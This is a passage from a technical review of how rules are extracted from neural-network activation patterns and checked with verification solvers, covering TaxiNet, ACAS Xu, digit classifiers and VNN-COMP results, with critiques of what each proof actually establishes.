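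The images are also frames from a moving aircraft, and neighbouring frames look alike. For the distance property, Kadron and colleagues found 62 unbroken sequences that satisfied the pattern for correct behaviour, one of them 236 images long. For the angle, the longest had 795 images. A support of 1,792 therefore represents far fewer than 1,792 different situations. The test set may have the same problem. Its 2,777 images are exactly a fifth of 13,885, so both sets may have come from the same recordings. If the split was random, many test images would have a near copy in the training set.

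### Starting from one input or from a whole class

Gopinath and colleagues also described a method in 2019 that needs just one input and no tree. It starts from an input whose output has the property and fixes every neuron in the state that this input produces. It then frees whole layers, beginning with the last, and calls a solver each time to check that the rule still holds. When freeing a layer breaks the proof, the method goes through that layer's neurons one by one and frees those it can. For the input (1, −1) in the two-input network, it frees the second layer but not the first, and ends with the rule "first on, second off".

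The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, or about 56 for an ACAS Xu network. The result is a pattern that is proved to be closed and from which no neuron can be dropped. But a single call can take hours, the support is often tiny, and the method needs a solver that can handle the network.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, start from a whole class of inputs, such as all the training images of the digit 1, and look for one pattern that most of them share. They set a fraction δ and count how often each neuron is on. If at least a fraction δ of the images turn a neuron on, the pattern has it on. If at most 1 − δ do, the pattern has it off. All other neurons stay free. Lowering δ lets more neurons qualify, so the pattern becomes stricter. For the digit 1, on a network with four layers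 of 256 neurons, they counted these test images:

| δ | Images of 1 that satisfy the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The pattern for δ = 0.99 covers only 84 per cent of the test images because δ applies to each neuron separately. An image doesn't match the pattern if it differs on any one of several hundred neurons, so the exceptions for each neuron add up. A solver proved that the network classifies every input satisfying this pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any training image.

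Counting is poorly suited to steering, which lacks the natural classes that digits have. In the steering network, the class would be "within tolerance", which means all offsets from −3 to 3. If the recordings are spread evenly over that range, each of the two neurons is on for about a third of them. Neither is consistent enough to enter the pattern at δ = 0.99, so the method returns an empty pattern, which every offset satisfies. A tree can instead give each side of the line its own pattern.

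In a follow-up, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for neurons that such patterns don't need. Their most thorough algorithm, Coarsen, frees one neuron at a time and keeps it free if the solver can still prove the rule. StochCoarsen frees random groups. OptAdvPrune starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. It keeps the neurons whose states in those examples conflict with the pattern, and calls the solver only at the end. For the digit 0 on the same network, they report:

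| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Freeing 271 neurons raised coverage by 27 percentage points, and the proof still held. The starting figure may be a little low, since the 2023 counts for this digit and network give 79 per cent. "Minimal" means only that no further neuron can be freed, so a smaller pattern may exist. The pattern may not meet even this definition, because Coarsen keeps a neuron whenever the solver runs past five minutes.

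The gain was smaller on ACAS Xu. For head-on encounters with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, a pattern mined from the whole "weak left" region covered 26 per cent of that region, and the coarsened pattern covered 32 per cent.

### Performance on new data

The best evidence on how well tree-based rules generalise comes from feature-guided analysis, a variant of Prophecy in which the property is a visible feature of the image, such as a centre line or a shadow, instead of a correct output. A 2023 study by some of Prophecy's developers tested it on TaxiNet with 450 annotated images. All the rules were pure in training, but their test precision averaged only 77 per cent. Precision was 13.5 per cent for the rule for "the aircraft is on the centre line" and zero for the rule for "no skid marks", which only five training images had supported.

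Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate that study. Boeing's data were proprietary and the code was not public, so they rewrote the program and applied it to handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma. Average test precision was above 99 per cent on both. Recall was 60 per cent for digits and 46 per cent for lymphoma, but it reached 82 and 84 per cent on other networks, while precision barely changed.

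That is encouraging, but the conditions were easier than TaxiNet's. Each digit had about 6,000 training images. In six of the ten digit rules, the first condition concerns the final dense layer's neuron with the same number as the digit, which is presumably the network's score for that digit. A rule based on that score will naturally agree with the network's answer. The lymphoma labels are similarly circular. The dataset labels whole slides, not the small patches that the network classifies, so Formica and colleagues used the network's own answers as labels and kept only the patches where it was more than 95 per cent confident.

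In the 2026 study, Formica and colleagues increased recall by joining several pure rules with "or". The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so each input satisfies at most one of the rules and their recalls add up. Joining the ten largest rules raised average test recall from 60 to 85 per cent on digits and from 54 to 85 per cent on lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. Higher recall requires longer rules. On the digits, reaching 95 per cent recall in training raised the average number of conditions from about 20 to about 780. Including small leaves also adds recall, but the evidence for their rules is weaker. On another lymphoma network, one combined rule reached 100 per cent recall in training, but its test precision dropped from 99.6 to 93.5 per cent.

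The least encouraging result comes from the 2025 Prophecy paper, in which Gopinath and colleagues used the method to find out when CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, confuses cars and trucks. CLIP misclassified 97 of their 497 images, and each image gave 263,168 activation values. The best rule for correct classification had a support of 277 and 100 per cent precision in training, but only 67 per cent precision on test images. The precision of the rule for incorrect classification fell from 100 to 36 per cent.

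The rule's 67 per cent precision is no better than guessing "correct" for every test image. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so that guess would also be right 67 per cent of the time. The rule's pattern matched 69 of the 100 and 34 of the 49, or 69 per cent of each group, so it carried no information about whether CLIP was right. With 263,168 values to choose from and fewer than 350 training images, a tree can find pure leaves by chance.

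The same paper also reports rules for a small digit classifier, where the tree had far more images and far fewer neurons to learn from. An on/off rule for the digit 2 had a support of 917 and kept 95 per cent precision on test data. A rule for misclassified images had a support of 54 and kept 80 per cent precision. Accurate networks make few mistakes, so rules about mistakes are usually based on less data.

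### What a statistical guarantee asserts

Analysts often stop at testing because proof is expensive. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that most versions of the checking problem are co-NP-complete, meaning that confirming a rule is as hard as the NP-complete search for a counterexample. For large networks, Gopinath and colleagues proposed a weaker target in 2019:

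E(P(F(X)) | σ(X)) ≥ τ.

Here X is an input drawn at random from some distribution, and P is 1 when the output has the property and 0 when it doesn't. The formula means that at least a fraction τ of the inputs from this distribution that satisfy the pattern produce an output with the property. It allows exceptions, so it doesn't guarantee the property for any particular input.

The fraction of matching inputs for which the command is within tolerance also depends on the input distribution. The false steering rule "if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the command is within tolerance" is an example. If offsets are spread evenly from −4 to 4, those that satisfy the pattern lie between 1 and 4, and the command is within tolerance for two thirds of them. If the vehicle never strays beyond 3, the fraction is 1, even though the network and the rule are the same.

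An analyst with a finite test set can only estimate this fraction. Suppose n test inputs satisfy the pattern and all of them have the property. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so the analyst can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is about 3 per cent for 100 inputs and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

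The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use, and that the analyst fixed the pattern before looking at them. Training data fail the second condition because the tree-learning algorithm selected the pattern for having no exceptions in that data, so a support of 1,792 can't be used directly as n in the formula.

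If TaxiNet's five-neuron pattern matched the same share of the test set as of the original images, it would cover about 358 of the 2,777 test images. If none of those were failures, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.8 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in all 396 patterns at once, each with that much test data, the bound for each would rise to about 2.5 per cent. Both calculations treat every image as an independent draw. If the 358 images came from ten separate sequences, and the images within a sequence always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only ten draws, and the bound for a single pattern would rise to 26 per cent.

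## Proving an extracted rule with a solver

Test data can show that an extracted rule rarely fails. Showing that it never fails, at least within some region, takes a solver.

### The query

For a rule "if pattern σ holds, the output has property P", the solver looks for an input x such that

σ(x) is true and P(F(x)) is false.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the rule, an input that fits is a counterexample, and a timeout settles nothing.

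The query represents the network as a list of constraints. Weighted sums become linear equations. A ReLU with sum s and output v becomes v = max(s, 0), which normally requires the solver to consider two cases. A pattern fixes the case for every neuron it includes. When a pattern has a neuron on, Geng and colleagues replace its ReLU constraint in Marabou with v = s and s ≥ 0. For a neuron that is off, the equivalent is v = 0 and s ≤ 0.

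Proving that a network chooses category c takes one query for each other category, because the claim is false if any other category scores at least as well. This means nine queries for a digit and four for an ACAS Xu advisory.

The analyst has to negate the property exactly. In the two-input network from earlier sections, the rule "if the second neuron is off, the network chooses the first category" is false because both scores are zero at inputs such as (−1, 0). If the query requires the second score to be strictly higher, the solver finds no counterexample and the false rule passes. The query has to require a second score at least as high as the first. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues used the strict inequality in their queries, so their proofs, as written, rule out a higher score for another category but not a tie.

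A solver also returns "unsatisfiable" if no input satisfies the pattern. This cannot happen with a rule from a decision tree, because at least one recorded input satisfies its pattern. An analyst who assembles a pattern by counting each neuron separately may produce one that no input satisfies.

Most current solvers handle the remaining free neurons by branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. The solver computes a set that contains every output the network can produce under the current constraints, and usually some that it can't. If every output in the set has the property, the search is over. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, splits the problem into two cases, with the neuron on or off, and repeats the calculation for each. Fixing more neurons usually makes the set a tighter estimate of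 the network's possible outputs.

The cases form a tree. Each case fixes some neurons on and others off and leaves the rest free, so it is an activation pattern. Starting from an extracted pattern lets the solver begin several levels down the tree and skip every branch that conflicts with the pattern.

### Prophecy's proving loop

The 2025 version of Prophecy automates the proof. For a chosen output label, it takes the rule with the highest support and collects the recorded inputs that satisfy the rule's pattern. It then computes two boxes. The input box runs from the smallest to the largest recorded value of each input coordinate. The layer box does the same for every neuron in the rule's layer, including neurons that the pattern leaves free. Gopinath and colleagues then run up to three rounds of queries:

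1. The input can lie anywhere in the input box, and the layer's values can lie anywhere in the layer box.
2. The input can still lie anywhere in its box, but the layer's values must equal those of one recorded input.
3. The input itself must equal that recorded input.

Each round has one query per remaining rival label. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the loop removes that label from the list. Labels with a counterexample or a timeout stay on the list for the next round.

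A proof in the first round covers every input that stays within both boxes, including all the supporting inputs. Each condition in a pattern limits a single neuron, so a box around values that meet the conditions lies entirely inside the pattern. Inputs that satisfy the pattern but fall outside at least one box can still break the rule.

The steering network's false rule "if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the command is within tolerance" would pass this way. Suppose the recorded offsets are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The input box then runs from 1.5 to 3, and the layer box limits h₁ to between 0.5 and 2 and fixes h₂ at zero. The rule fails only beyond an offset of 3, so the loop would succeed in its first round. The solver's answer is correct for the boxes, but it does not prove the rule.

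The second round proves far less than the first. In an ordinary feed-forward network, a layer's values determine the output. Fixing all of them to the values recorded for one input therefore fixes the output, which the analyst already knows has the property. The proof extends only to other inputs that produce exactly the same layer values.

The third round checks only one recorded input, which the analyst could do by running the network once. Gopinath and colleagues include this round because it always succeeds, so the loop is guaranteed to end. This also means that the solver eventually proves something for every rule with a supporting input, even if the rule itself is false. A report that Prophecy proved a rule is therefore informative only if it also states the round in which the proof succeeded.

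In the stricter 2019 procedure, Gopinath and colleagues added conditions to the pattern when a proof failed. They first fixed the state of every neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the supporting inputs, so the pattern still covered all of those inputs. If the solver still couldn't prove the rule, they fixed the whole layer to the states produced by a single input. If that failed too, they discarded the rule. A successful proof covered every input that satisfied the narrower pattern.

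### Two rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues tried the 2025 loop on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 32 neurons and a final dense layer of 10. In the first round, they proved a rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332 images, in 15 seconds.

This rule was easy to prove. Its conditions apply to the final layer, which has one neuron per digit, so they limit the scores directly. The neuron for 5 must be above 2,202.6, while the neurons for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 all have upper limits of 1,778.3 or less, so none of those eight digits can outscore 5, whatever the earlier layers compute. The solver only had to rule out 9, because its upper limit of 2,664 is above the lower limit for 5.

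The boxes are probably not very restrictive here. Across 4,332 handwritten images, most pixels near the centre will take nearly their full range of values, so the input box should exclude little except images with ink near the edges.

A rule for the digit 2 was harder to prove. It uses on/off conditions in the 32-neuron layer and has a support of 917. In the first round, the solver excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so the network's answer for any image inside the boxes is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The full rule may well be true inside the boxes, since the solver found no counterexample. The whole process took 20 minutes.

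Gopinath and colleagues also give the commands for checking an ACAS Xu rule with the 2025 tool but report no result. The published ACAS Xu proofs with this method come from their 2019 paper.

### Splitting a proof in two

Engineers often start from a requirement on the whole network. It has the form "A implies B", where A describes a set of inputs, such as a kind of encounter between two aircraft, and B describes the required output. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used layer patterns to break such proofs into two smaller ones. They look for a layer pattern σ and then prove

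A implies σ, and σ implies B.

The first proof needs only the part of the network up to the pattern's layer. The negation of the pattern is that at least one of its neurons has the wrong state. The second proof doesn't involve A, so an analyst can reuse it for every requirement with the same output.

They tested this on three requirements for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In all three, the network must advise "clear of conflict":

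- Property 1: the intruder is far away and the drone is flying at least 19 times as fast.
- Property 2: the intruder is at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the drone's nose, on either side, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The two aircraft can have almost any speeds.
- Property 3: the encounter is similar, but the intruder is on one side only, and the distance and both speeds have narrower ranges.

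For each of the three requirements, they chose the pattern that covered the most recorded inputs in A. Each time, this was the fifth-layer pattern described earlier.

| | Recorded inputs in A that satisfy the pattern | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes in total |
| Property 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | no result after 12 hours | longest parallel job 2 h 10 min |
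| Property 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | longest parallel job 1 h 30 min |

The proof of Property 1 mostly followed the plan. The pattern coincided with "clear of conflict" in every recorded case, but it left too many neurons free to guarantee that advisory for every possible input. Gopinath and colleagues had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before the second proof, which took 5 minutes, succeeded.

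Fixing more neurons makes "σ implies B" easier to prove but "A implies σ" harder, since every input in A must put all 48 neurons in the specified states. For property 1, the solver proved in 2 minutes that every input in A does so. The drone's large speed advantage and the long distance presumably make the encounters in A similar enough for the network to process them alike.

For the other two properties, about 31 and 42 per cent of the recorded inputs in A did not satisfy the pattern, so "A implies σ" was false and the plan could not work. Gopinath and colleagues divided A instead. For each recorded input that did satisfy the pattern, they took the states of all neurons up to the fifth layer, which form a closed pattern. They then checked in parallel that A together with each closed pattern implies "clear of conflict". The checks finished within an hour for property 2 and within 6 minutes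 for property 3.

The rest of A still had to be checked. The region of a closed pattern has flat sides at awkward angles, so they used linear programming to find a box inside each region. They then cut the part of A outside these boxes into pieces and checked those in parallel too. The longest times in the table come from this stage. Because the boxes are smaller than the regions they lie in, this stage rechecked some areas that earlier proofs had covered, but all of A was checked.

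The times for properties 2 and 3 aren't directly comparable, because the direct proof was a single job and the parallel figure is the time of the longest of many jobs. Gopinath and colleagues don't report how many jobs there were, but their server had eight cores, and eight jobs of 2 hours 10 minutes would use more than 17 hours of processor time, well over the 12 hours they allowed for the direct proof. An analyst could also cut A into pieces and check them in parallel without activation patterns, but Gopinath and colleagues didn't test this. The results show that these requirements could be proved in an afternoon on that machine, but not how much the patterns contributed.

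Property 1 is a fairer test because its 7 minutes are the total time for both proofs. The speed-up is more than fourfold, though this is for one requirement on one network. The comparison excludes the time to learn the patterns, which averaged only 45 seconds per layer.

### Rules in terms of flight quantities

The 3,600 closed ACAS Xu rules took an average of one minute each to prove, or about 60 hours of solver time in total. For each rule, Gopinath and colleagues also computed a box inside the pattern's region. The box gives a range for each of the five inputs, so an aviation expert can read it without knowing about neurons.

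The paper lists 20 of these boxes. In one, the distance can vary from 37,087 to 60,760, the drone's speed from 837 to 1,200 and the intruder's speed from 232 to 611, and the advisory is always "clear of conflict". But in all 20, the intruder's relative heading varies by at most 0.01 radians, and in most it does not vary at all. The linear program could not extend a box beyond the values in the supporting data, so if all the supporting inputs had the same heading, the box had no width in that dimension, even if the proved region was wider.

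A solver can also show which inputs a rule depends on. Gopinath and colleagues took a recorded input that satisfied a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" and held all five of its quantities fixed. They then freed one quantity at a time, leaving it free if the solver could still show that the pattern held. For an intruder at a distance of 48,608, at an angle of −3.14 and with a relative heading of −2.83, neither aircraft's speed mattered. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

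### Proofs for patterns that span several layers

Geng and colleagues used Marabou to check the patterns they had mined by counting. These patterns can include neurons from every layer. Their work responds to a weakness in the usual proofs about image networks. Each proof covers all images that differ from one starting image by at most ε in every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest ε for digits in the 2021 solver competition was 0.05. Any two images of the same digit in the dataset differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so proofs around the training images cover none of the test images.

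One experiment used an image of the digit 1 and an ε of 0.2. Without a pattern, Marabou found counterexamples for three rival digits and timed out on the others. When inputs also had to satisfy the pattern for the digit 1, the loosest version (δ = 1.00) excluded two of the nine rivals, and the stricter version (δ = 0.99) excluded all nine.

That stricter pattern was also proved sufficient without any limit on ε. This is the whole-space proof mentioned in the previous section, and unlike a first-round proof from Prophecy, it does not require a box around recorded data.

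The result does not extend to every digit. Geng and colleagues also tested seven images for which earlier work had found counterexamples at ε = 0.05. With the δ = 0.99 patterns added, Marabou proved that all seven kept their labels at 0.05 and that six did at 0.3. The exception was an image of a 9, for which Marabou found a counterexample that the network classifies as a 4. This counterexample satisfies the pattern for 9, so it also refutes the broader rule, with no limit on ε, that every input satisfying the pattern is a 9.

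Rules for different digits can also contradict each other. If an input satisfies the patterns for both 3 and 8, at least one of the two rules must be false. With the loosest patterns, Geng and colleagues could construct such an input for any pair of digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap. Some pairs needed no solver, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires the same neuron to be off.

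The results were weaker for a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. Geng and colleagues tested seven images against a single rival class each, with a limit of 30 minutes. At ε = 0.12, ten times the usual size for this network, they succeeded for none of the images with δ = 0.99 and for three with δ = 0.90. But the earlier counts for the digit 1 suggest that patterns as strict as δ = 0.90 may cover very few real images.

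### What current solvers can handle

Solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Their developers compare them every year in the VNN-COMP competition, whose organisers run all the tools on rented hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors, came first, as it had the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026. Marabou, the solver that Prophecy calls, did not compete that year.

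ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller tests. The 2026 competition had 186 ACAS Xu queries across all 45 networks, with a combined time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. All thirteen tools entered this part. A solver that needed five hours for a query, as Reluplex did for property 3, would score nothing on that query.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. At least four of the thirteen tools did not attempt it. Each of its 18 queries tests whether small changes to one photograph can alter the label. Some queries allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify for their size. For the transformer part of the competition, the α,β-CROWN team used image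 transformers with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Network size is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver can prove a rule about a network. The VGG-16 queries cover the immediate surroundings of one image, while the ACAS Xu queries cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. An activation-pattern rule without input limits covers every input that satisfies the pattern, however far apart those inputs are, so it is more like an ACAS Xu query on a network with many more input variables. Geng and colleagues proved their rule for the digit 1 over the whole input space on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

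Competition queries usually set conditions only on a network's inputs and outputs, but an analyst could include an activation pattern by copying hidden neurons to the output layer. One set of queries, for an aircraft taxiing controller, already copies inputs this way. Its property compares the steering output with a formula based on the input. The file format did not allow such comparisons, so the researchers who proposed the queries added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer.

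Not every tool proves its "unsatisfiable" answers, also. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. It returns "unsatisfiable" if the range it has found contains no violation, although the true range may be wider. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network, and a valid one settles a disagreement between two tools. They have no equally simple check for a claimed proof.

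### Reusing what a solver has learned

Recent work also makes the search faster. In branch and bound, a solver normally fixes one neuron at a time and recalculates its estimate after each step. Ren and colleagues fix several at once and then search backwards or forwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems with digit and photograph classifiers, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

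A solver can also avoid repeating work when an analyst asks many similar questions about one network, as happens when checking extracted rules. Solvers usually start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, changed Marabou so that it keeps its conflicts from one query to the next. A conflict is a combination of on/off states for which the solver has shown that no input in the region violates the property. Each conflict is therefore a small proved rule that any input in that region with this activation pattern has an acceptable output.

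A conflict stays valid for a later query if three conditions hold:

- The network is the same.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- Every output that counts as a violation in the new query also counted as one in the old query.

Under these conditions, any violation in the new query would also be a violation in the old one, and the solver has already ruled one out for this combination of states. Elsaleh and colleagues pass the stored conflicts to a second program that solves purely logical problems. At each step of the search, this program checks whether the current states contain a known conflict or force the state of another neuron.

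| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest safe ε for images of digits | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160, rising to 185, of 1,000 |
| Checking a safety certificate for spacecraft docking | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489, rising to 491, of 491 |

The speed-ups of 1.35-fold and 1.92-fold are useful, but they don't change which problems are feasible. The digit network had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and more than 800 of the 1,000 tasks still ran out of time. In a third test, Elsaleh and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a traffic-sign network's answer. Reuse barely changed the average size of the final set, which was 844 pixels instead of 849.

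When a query in the docking task timed out, Elsaleh and colleagues cut its input region in half and checked each half separately, keeping all the conflicts learned so far. If both checks succeed, the proof covers the whole original region. When a query in Prophecy's first round times out, splitting the input box this way may be better than shrinking the claim to a single recorded input. Prophecy could reuse conflicts only while checking the same rival label, because a win by a different rival is a different violation. Retraining the network would invalidate all the stored conflicts.

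## What was proved about the aircraft taxiing networks

A taxiing network returns a distance and an angle, which are judged by how far they are from the aircraft's real position, whereas for a network that chooses among categories, the solver only has to compare scores. In 2021, Kadron and colleagues set out to prove properties of TaxiNet and TinyNet, but they only proved a property weaker than correctness, and only for TinyNet.

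### The missing true position

To prove the rule "if pattern σ holds, the distance estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance", a solver would have to search for an image x such that

σ(x) is true and |y₀(x) − y₀*(x)| > 1.

The obstacle is the missing formula for the true distance y₀*(x), which Kadron and colleagues knew only for their recorded images.

Leaving y₀* as a free variable does not help, because the solver can always choose a value 2 metres from the estimate and return it as a counterexample. Fixing y₀* at the value recorded for one image gives a valid query, but it checks a robustness property instead, namely that the estimate stays near this value for all similar inputs. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that only the labelled image at the centre of such a region has a known correct output, so the network's output can be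 stable and still wrong.

Some inputs have no single correct value. Suppose the centre line is worn away in places, and two positions 3 metres apart produce the same 128 brightness values. TinyNet has to return the same estimate for both, and no estimate is within 1 metre of both positions. Yang and Rinard allow for this by comparing the output with every position that could have produced the image and using the largest error.

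Other inputs have no correct output, because no camera on a taxiway could produce them. A solver searches these too unless the query excludes them.

### TaxiNet and current solvers

Marabou could not handle TaxiNet's ELUs and convolutions, so Kadron and colleagues tried training a simpler ReLU network on the same data, but it was not accurate enough.

Current tools can handle both features. Marabou has since handled convolutions in the 2025 digit proofs by Gopinath and colleagues. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA, supports convolutions and smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, according to Kaulen and colleagues. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) extends α,β-CROWN to general nonlinear functions and demonstrates it on functions including the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and sine. This extension is included in auto_LiRPA, a library for computing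 bounds on a network's outputs.

The ELU is no harder than these, because

ELU(s) = ReLU(s) − α·ReLU(1 − eˢ).

A tool that can bound ReLUs and exponentials can therefore bound an ELU. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes five properties of the ELU in its benchmark, such as that the function never decreases. These properties concern only the function, not a network built from it.

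It is less certain that a solver would finish, because TaxiNet takes 216,000 input values, compared with TinyNet's 128. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) used α,β-CROWN on a braking controller with convolutional layers and activation functions other than ReLU. But they attached an image generator to the controller, so the solver searched over the few numbers that determine the image rather than its pixels.

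A current tool might well prove an output range for TaxiNet in a very small region around one image. Proving one for a region large enough to contain a whole sequence of images would be much harder. The proved limit on the distance estimate would also have to be tighter than 10 metres to be informative, because TaxiNet's code already clamps the estimate to that range. Even with a faster solver, there would be no true position to compare the estimate with.

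### Output-range proofs for TinyNet

For TinyNet, Kadron and colleagues replaced correctness with an output range and worked through four steps:

1. Extract patterns that go with a distance estimate inside a chosen limit θ.
2. Find sequences of consecutive images that all satisfy the same pattern.
3. Form the input box around the sequence, using the smallest and largest recorded value of each of the 128 brightness values.
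4. Use Marabou to check that |y₀(x)| ≤ θ for every x that lies in the box and satisfies the pattern.

They used the 51,462 images and limits of 10, 8 and 5 metres. With the 10-metre limit, they obtained proofs for 33 of the 111 sequences that had at least five images, or 30 per cent. The longest stretch they could prove had 17 images with the 10-metre limit and 9 with the limits of 8 and 5 metres. They ran similar experiments on the angle but give no figures for them.

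Long sequences were harder. Adding an image can widen the box, giving the solver more inputs to cover, but can never shrink it. A lower limit also makes the task harder because more outputs count as violations.

The patterns also tended to hold only briefly. For the 5-metre limit, the pattern with the most support covered 750 images, but these were spread over 108 sequences, which averaged about seven images each and were at most 18 images long.

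The box contains many inputs that are not taxiway pictures. Take just two neighbouring squares of the reduced image, and suppose the bright centre line moves from the left square to the right one between two frames:

| Input | Left square | Right square | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| first frame | 0.8 | 0.2 | line on the left |
| second frame | 0.2 | 0.8 | line on the right |
| a corner of the box | 0.8 | 0.8 | two lines |
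| another corner | 0.2 | 0.2 | no line |

The box contains both corners because the two squares vary independently. A proof has to cover these corners unless the pattern excludes them, and a counterexample may be one of them. With 128 squares, there are far more such combinations.

Some of these inputs would be easy to rule out. TinyNet's preprocessing gives every picture a mean of 0.5. In the two-square example, a picture with two lines has a mean of 0.8 and one with no line has a mean of 0.2, so neither could reach the network. A fixed mean is a linear equation, which Marabou can handle, but Kadron and colleagues' query doesn't include it. Adding it would probably have excluded some impossible inputs and might have made a few failed proofs succeed.

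Kadron and colleagues call a proved property a temporal invariant over the sequence, meaning that it holds throughout that stretch of taxiing. It holds for the recorded frames and for any other input inside the box that satisfies the pattern. The proof would not cover a new image taken at the same spot in different light if even one square fell outside its recorded range.

An output range limits the error if the true position is partly known. Suppose every image in a sequence is taken from between 1 and 2 metres to one side of the line, and the solver proves that the estimate stays between −5 and 5 metres. The error is then at most 7 metres for any image taken from those positions and covered by the proof. This guarantee is valid, but the bound is seven times the tolerance that Boeing specified.

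### Counterexamples and their conversion to full-size images

In a separate experiment with 7,385 reduced images, Kadron and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the 10-metre limit. They took 58 sequences of at least two images, and Marabou found counterexamples for 19 of them. The 33 proofs came from a different selection of sequences, so the two success rates can't be added together.

Each counterexample satisfies the same pattern as the recorded images in its sequence, and its brightness values all fall within their range, yet the network's estimated position is more than 10 metres from the line. The extracted rule had no exceptions in the data, but the solver's counterexample shows that it fails for some inputs that closely resemble the data.

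A counterexample consists of 128 brightness values, which are hard for an engineer to interpret. Kadron and colleagues therefore converted each one back into a full-size picture. They searched the sequence for the recorded image whose reduced version was closest to the counterexample, took its full-size original, and adjusted the brightness of the part that TinyNet uses. The reduction discards information, so the match is only approximate. When they reduced the 19 new pictures, 17 still satisfied the pattern.

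That check is useful, but Kadron and colleagues don't report the more important result, which is how many of the 17 still produced an estimate beyond 10 metres after the conversion. A small change in brightness could bring the estimate back within the limit without changing the state of any neuron in the pattern.

In each counterexample, the solver found an estimate outside the limit, but the aircraft itself may be anywhere. The paper describes these as scenarios in which the aircraft could run off the runway, but if the aircraft is near the centre line, such an estimate could make the controller steer sharply for one frame, and whether the aircraft then leaves the runway depends on the frames that follow. The counterexamples are best used as images to test in a simulator, and the recorded sequence around each one gives the engineer a realistic setting for the test.

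### What the pattern contributed

This procedure uses an activation pattern to select the sequence, which determines the box, and also adds the pattern to the query as an extra condition.

Kadron and colleagues found that some proofs succeeded without requiring inputs to match the activation pattern. These proofs give a stronger result, because they show that the network's estimate is within the limit for every input in the box. They don't report how many proofs were of this kind, so it is unclear how useful the pattern is as a condition.

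To test whether patterns help in selecting sequences, the researchers also tried random sequences of images that had acceptable estimates but did not have to share a pattern. They obtained no proofs for these sequences. They concluded that patterns identify images that the network processes alike, and therefore regions where its output is likely to be consistent.

The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly. The paper gives neither the number nor the length of the random sequences, and it doesn't compare the sizes of the boxes. If the random sequences contained images from different parts of the taxiway, their boxes would have been much larger. Any method of grouping similar images, including taking five consecutive frames, would then have done better. A fairer test would compare sequences that share a pattern with sequences that don't, using sequences of the same length with boxes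 of similar size.

### An interval built from the training outputs

The 2025 version of Prophecy has another substitute for correctness, the widened interval that Gopinath and colleagues used for the airfoil-noise network. That network estimates a sound level from five measurements, including frequency and the airfoil's angle of attack.

If m and M are the smallest and largest outputs among the training inputs that satisfy the pattern, and t is the tolerance, the solver checks that

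m − t < F(x) < M + t.

This interval depends on the pattern, unlike the fixed limits used for TinyNet. If a pattern covers only images taken about 2 metres to one side of the line, the interval will be narrow and close to 2.

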